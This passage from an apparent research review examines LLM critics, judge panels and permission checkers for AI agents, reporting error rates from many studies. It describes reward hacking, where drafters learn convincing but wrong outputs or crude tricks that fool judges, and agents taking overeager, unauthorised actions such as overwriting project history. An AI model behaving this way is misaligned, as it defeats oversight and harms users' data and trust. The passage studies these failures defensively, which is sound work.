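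With 15 bad drafts in every 100, those rates would leave about 10 false acceptances instead of 12, so a 30-step task would still almost certainly contain one. The veto helps so little because the judges miss the same errors. If each judge independently rejected 25% of invalid comments, at least four of the 14 would reject 48% of them, and fewer than 2% would be missed by all 14. The actual share missed by all 14 was 26%, and no voting rule could have caught those.

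Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang repeatedly asked individual models to pick the better of two answers. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

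effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table applies this formula to five votes from each of these model families. It also includes two panels of different models, one from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and the other from Hossain and colleagues.

| Panel | Votes | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
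| Nine different judges | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten different judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Different models give more information than repeated samples from one model, but Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Unanimous approval from their ten judges was still equivalent to only 3.5 independent votes.

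Across Yang and colleagues' repeated-vote panels, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation between votes reduced the typical error to less than one point. This is better evidence of the weakness of panels than the small gain from adding votes to the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. That judge was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

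Panels can still help if most judges detect the error. Iyengar compared one verdict with a majority vote of nine, with each verdict coming from a model picked at random from a group of eight. On graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. This raised the share of questions the system answered correctly by 3.3 points when it had 16 candidate answers to choose from. On mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more right answers but also raised false acceptances from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of correct final answers barely changed, because a majority vote reinforces whichever verdict most judges would already give.

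Close votes are especially unreliable. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested seven judges on computer code. When the vote was close enough for a single judge to decide it, false rejections rose from 7.5% to 33.7% and false acceptances from 39.1% to 53.6%. The panel had more strict judges than lenient ones, which may explain why false rejections rose more. Adding another similar judge is unlikely to settle a close vote. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead uses a check that consults evidence when the judges accept an answer but there is a high risk that they share the same error.

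### Critics that look things up

ACCORD checks the evidence for every action that would change something, such as placing an order. In a separate call, a model reads the proposed action and the record, points out relevant facts the agent has overlooked, and can make read-only lookups to find missing ones. It then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the agent receives the conflicting evidence without the critic's opinion and tries again. After a set number of rejections, the system runs the action anyway.

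Because ACCORD's code wasn't public, Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and compared it with their own method, which looks for evidence against an action. The table shows the share of tasks completed on AppWorld's harder test set.

| Tested by | Agent's model | No check | ACCORD | Evidence against the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 42.0% | 62.6% | Not tested |
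| Jiang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.4% | 84.2% | Not tested |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1% | 69.8% | Not tested |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| Oh and colleagues | MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Oh and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Oh and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |

The rebuilt version helped two models and made the other two slightly worse. Rival researchers filled in details that the original description didn't specify, so their choices could explain some of the shortfall.

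Most of ACCORD's largest gain came from instructions that tell the agent to explore first and to read content instead of guessing it. With GPT-5-mini, these instructions alone raised the score from 42.0% to 60.4%, and the critic's check added only 2.2 points. On the easier test set, the check added 6.0 points. In the same tests, when GPT-5-mini criticised its own proposed actions without lookups, its score fell from 42.0% to 40.1%, and on the household tasks from 70.6% to 62.4%. Jiang and colleagues found that the critic often made a wrong assumption about the environment and then confidently rejected an action because of it.

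Oh and colleagues trace part of the difference between the two methods to the default verdict. Under ACCORD's prompt, the critic must approve an action unless an observation confirms a violation, and it rejected 8.4% of the actions it checked. The other method, which looks for evidence against an action, rejected 54.4%. Each rejection means another draft, whether or not the original was wrong. In 53.1% of ACCORD's failures, the critic never looked anything up in the app where the fault was, compared with 11.3% of the other method's failures.

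Both methods use more computation than running the agent without a check. ACCORD used 1.7 to 3.0 times as much. Looking for evidence against actions used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much on the three models where it helped most, and the agent completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks.

Neither method can directly check a step that the agent never proposes. Missing changes were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested, with 24.9 per 100 tasks under ACCORD and 16.1 under their own method. The last chance to notice a missing change is when the agent declares the task finished. At that point, their critic objected in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, while ACCORD objected in 1.8% and 4.1%, respectively. Even the better critic therefore raised no objection at the end of about four in five failed tasks, although some of its objections may have led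 to repairs that turned failures into successes.

The trade-off is different for a web-research agent because its searches and page visits are themselves lookups. Checking a draft search by running another search would take about as long as running the draft and reading the results. The extra time is easier to justify before the final answer, because the agent has no later step in which to repair a mistake. In the concert-hall example, a critic could then open one more page to confirm the date of the first public concert before accepting the conductor's name.

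## What a stronger critic cannot guarantee

In a scheme like DualSpec, nothing checks the large model that supervises the small one. When the large model rejects a draft, it writes a replacement with full reasoning, and Zhong and colleagues run the replacement without verifying it.

### When the large model is wrong

An agent can make a mistake that the large model is prone to in two ways. If the small model drafts the mistake, the critic may accept it. If the small model drafts something better, the critic may reject it, and the large model may then make the mistake as the fallback. Raising τ helps in neither case, because it only sends more steps to the large model.

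Two models can do better together than either does alone, provided they fail on different steps.

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 75 | 15 |
| Large model wrong | 5 | 5 |

Out of 100 steps, the small model alone gets 80 right and the large model alone gets 90. A perfect critic would keep the small model's 80 correct drafts and send the other 20 to the fallback, which would get 15 of them right. The total would be 95, the most any critic could achieve with this fallback.

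The critic will probably misjudge some of the five steps that only the small model gets right, because the critic is the large model, which would have got them wrong itself. If it rejects all five drafts, the total drops to 90, no better than the large model alone. If it accepts three of the five but also accepts three of the 15 bad drafts that it could have corrected, the total is again 90. The mixed system beats the large model alone only when the critic accepts more good drafts on steps it would have got wrong than bad drafts on steps it would have got right.

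DualSpec offers little evidence of a gain over the large model, which it beat only once in the test of different drafters, by a single question. Mao and colleagues' agents provide stronger evidence, but they use a different setup, with four drafts at each step and a separate decision model as the critic.

### Weaker critics of stronger models

The scheme also needs a critic that is trustworthy and more capable than the drafter. A developer who has just built the most capable model available has no stronger critic for it. An older, smaller model may be easier to trust, so some researchers have a weaker critic check a stronger model instead. This loses the time savings, since the strong model now writes every step. It also may not work, because critics miss a larger share of errors as the models they judge improve.

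In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired Claude-4 Sonnet as the agent with much smaller Qwen3 models as critics. The critic gave feedback only when the agent was about to change something, such as a booking, or make a final recommendation. The agent then revised its action. The table shows the success rate in customer service and the average score, out of 100, in travel planning.

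| Critic | Customer service | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 32.8 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 61.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 62.5% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.2% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 65.3% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, trained as a critic | 65.5% | 41.8 |

Claude gained least from its own feedback, which fits the earlier finding that models are poor at judging their own answers. The small critics also had an easier job than the agent. In customer service, they compared one proposed action with the company's written rules and didn't have to know how to complete the task. Where no such rules exist, a small critic has less to check an action against. The gains are also modest, and half of the customer-service figure comes from only 50 airline tasks, each run five times.

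A weak critic may not need to reach a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only comments on an answer, and the strong model uses the comments to revise it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 40% alone and one with 8 billion solved 71.7%. With the smaller model's comments, the larger one solved 75%. The pair outperformed either model alone, but it solved only two more problems than the larger model, and the paper did not compare it with a larger model that revised its answer without comments.

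Another of their tests suggests that such a comparison matters. They gave a different strong model 16 attempts at each of a set of instruction-following tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 77.8% of tasks without revision, 90.8% with the weak model's comments, and 88.0% when every revision used a comment that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where one existed. Much of that gain may come from a second try. But on graduate-level science questions, the harmful comments eliminated the gain.

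Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer without comments as they would have answered with them. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on instruction following. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept a comment for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. This required someone to know the correct answers, which a supervisor lacks once the model is more capable than the supervisor.

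Debate is meant to get around this by giving the weak judge something small enough to check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and a second copy of it argue for or against the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Compared with hearing only the first copy defend its own answer, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. It made almost no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers.

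In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. On its own, the judge tested the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with three nodes the minimum is 5 and a sum of 3 is impossible. The judge checked this claim and changed its verdict, without having to solve the problem itself.

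Debate failed when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, or when the judge didn't check what the critic said. In one failure, the critic correctly noted that a program broke when n was 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case the program did not contain. In the successful pairs, the critic's opening message was enough, and later rebuttals did not change the scores.

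Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model to win these debates, and the other two studies didn't test a strong model that was trying to get a bad action past its critic. The three studies are evidence that a weak critic can help a cooperative model. Supervising the most capable model is worrying because it might not cooperate, and that case is much harder.

### Training a drafter on the critic's score

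Rejections take time, so a developer may want a drafter whose steps the critic rejects less often. One obvious way to get this is to save the verification scores and train the drafter to write more steps like those that scored well. Zhong and colleagues use the score only as a filter, which does not change the drafter. Training would make the drafter write more of whatever the critic scores highly, including bad steps that it overrates.

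Suppose 70% of drafts are good and get a margin of 3, 29% are obviously bad and get −1, and 1% are bad but convincing and get 6. The critic accepts drafts with a margin of at least τ = 2. In a simple model of training, each type's share is multiplied by e^(k × margin), where k measures how strongly training favors high margins, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to one.

| Training strength k | Good | Obviously bad | Convincing but bad | Accepted by the critic | Share of accepted drafts that are bad |
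|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter only) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 71% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 77% | 0.6% | 22% | 99% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | Almost 0% | 85% | Almost 100% | 85% |

A little training improves the drafter, but more training ruins it. The acceptance rate is near 100% in both cases, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell whether training has improved the drafter or ruined it.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured a similar effect on whole answers to grade-school mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the solutions, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When training rewarded correctness instead of the model's own verdict, no such gap appeared. Accuracy was low because the model had to answer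 without reasoning. When it could reason, most of its answers were correct, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

A stronger critic did not solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter model that played no part in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. Even requiring models from three different families to all accept an answer let through 55% of the wrong ones.

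Selecting outputs by a critic's score puts the same kind of pressure on the critic as training does. When Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each task and pick the ones it judged best, the gap between the model's acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 points, and the chosen programs were hardly any better than a single attempt.

The best defence in these tests was to make the critic write down its own answer before comparing it with the draft. On 128 of the mathematics problems, a critic told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The same critic accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This works only if the critic can solve the problem and there is one right answer, and it would use up most of the time DualSpec saves.

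Having the judge reason before its verdict is a weaker defence. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests, using a judge's score from 0 to 9 as the reward. Like Kwok and colleagues, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by token probability. When the judge answered immediately, the reward kept rising while ratings from a much larger reference model began to fall. Those ratings rose too when the judge reasoned first. But when they read the replies, they found that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned a kind of unhelpful reply that fooled both the reference model and GPT-4.1. The trained model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

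Some of the flaws that training can find are very crude. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges could mark a reply as correct when it contained little more than the words "Thought process:". In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that a model will first exploit the flaw of this kind with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already writes such a reply and how often the judge accepts it. If one trick appears in 2% of replies and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns a reward in 1.2% of replies. Another that appears in 0.5% of replies and is accepted 90% of the time earns a reward in only 0.45%, so training should find the first trick sooner.

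Of the 36 main training runs against seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The product identified the first flaw in all 12, and the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a reply that uses a trick is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so has a large effect on the model. However, Lyu and colleagues had taught the model the tricks beforehand, and three runs without that preparation showed no exploitation. The result is therefore more useful for auditing a critic before training than for estimating how often training leads to exploitation.

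### Useful steps that nobody permitted

A search that finds nothing wastes a turn, but a payment to the wrong person or a deleted folder may be impossible to recover. DualSpec's prompt doesn't cover whether the user allowed a step, so raising τ only requires more confidence that the step is useful.

An agent that can take such actions needs a separate permission check, and a high usefulness score should not make up for failing it. The simplest check is a set of fixed rules. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, the default settings let the agent edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permissions. It also has to ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

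*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that uses an isolated copy of the computer's state to run each command whose effects are hard to predict. A critic looks at what changed, and the system undoes the command if the critic blocks it. This gives the critic evidence that DualSpec's critic never has, but undoing a command can't take back a message or payment that has already left the machine.

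Human approval is the usual last resort, but it works badly when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in its coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's critic blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

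### Models that approve actions in deployed agents

Claude Code already relies on a critic for most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in its project, while most other actions go to the critic. The critic first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the action again, this time with written reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but, unlike DualSpec's critic, not the agent's reasoning, which might lead it to a bad decision. The table shows the error rates Anthropic reported.

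| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it removes some false rejections but also adds false acceptances. The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the critic identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

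OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The critic does not review actions inside the workspace. They warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI also tells developers to use it in addition to restricted workspaces and monitoring.

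*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates in an independent test of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' critics approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

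A more capable critic can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions to stronger models, wrong approvals rose slightly for Codex, from 77 to 82 out of 84, and for Qwen Code, from 25 to 26 out of 35. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. Adding a sentence to each request to state the request's limits made far more difference than using a stronger model.

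| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Some of the remaining errors came from weighing authorisation against risk. The Codex critic rates both. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk but approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

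The limits helped the agents even more than they helped the critics. When the agents had the limits from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.
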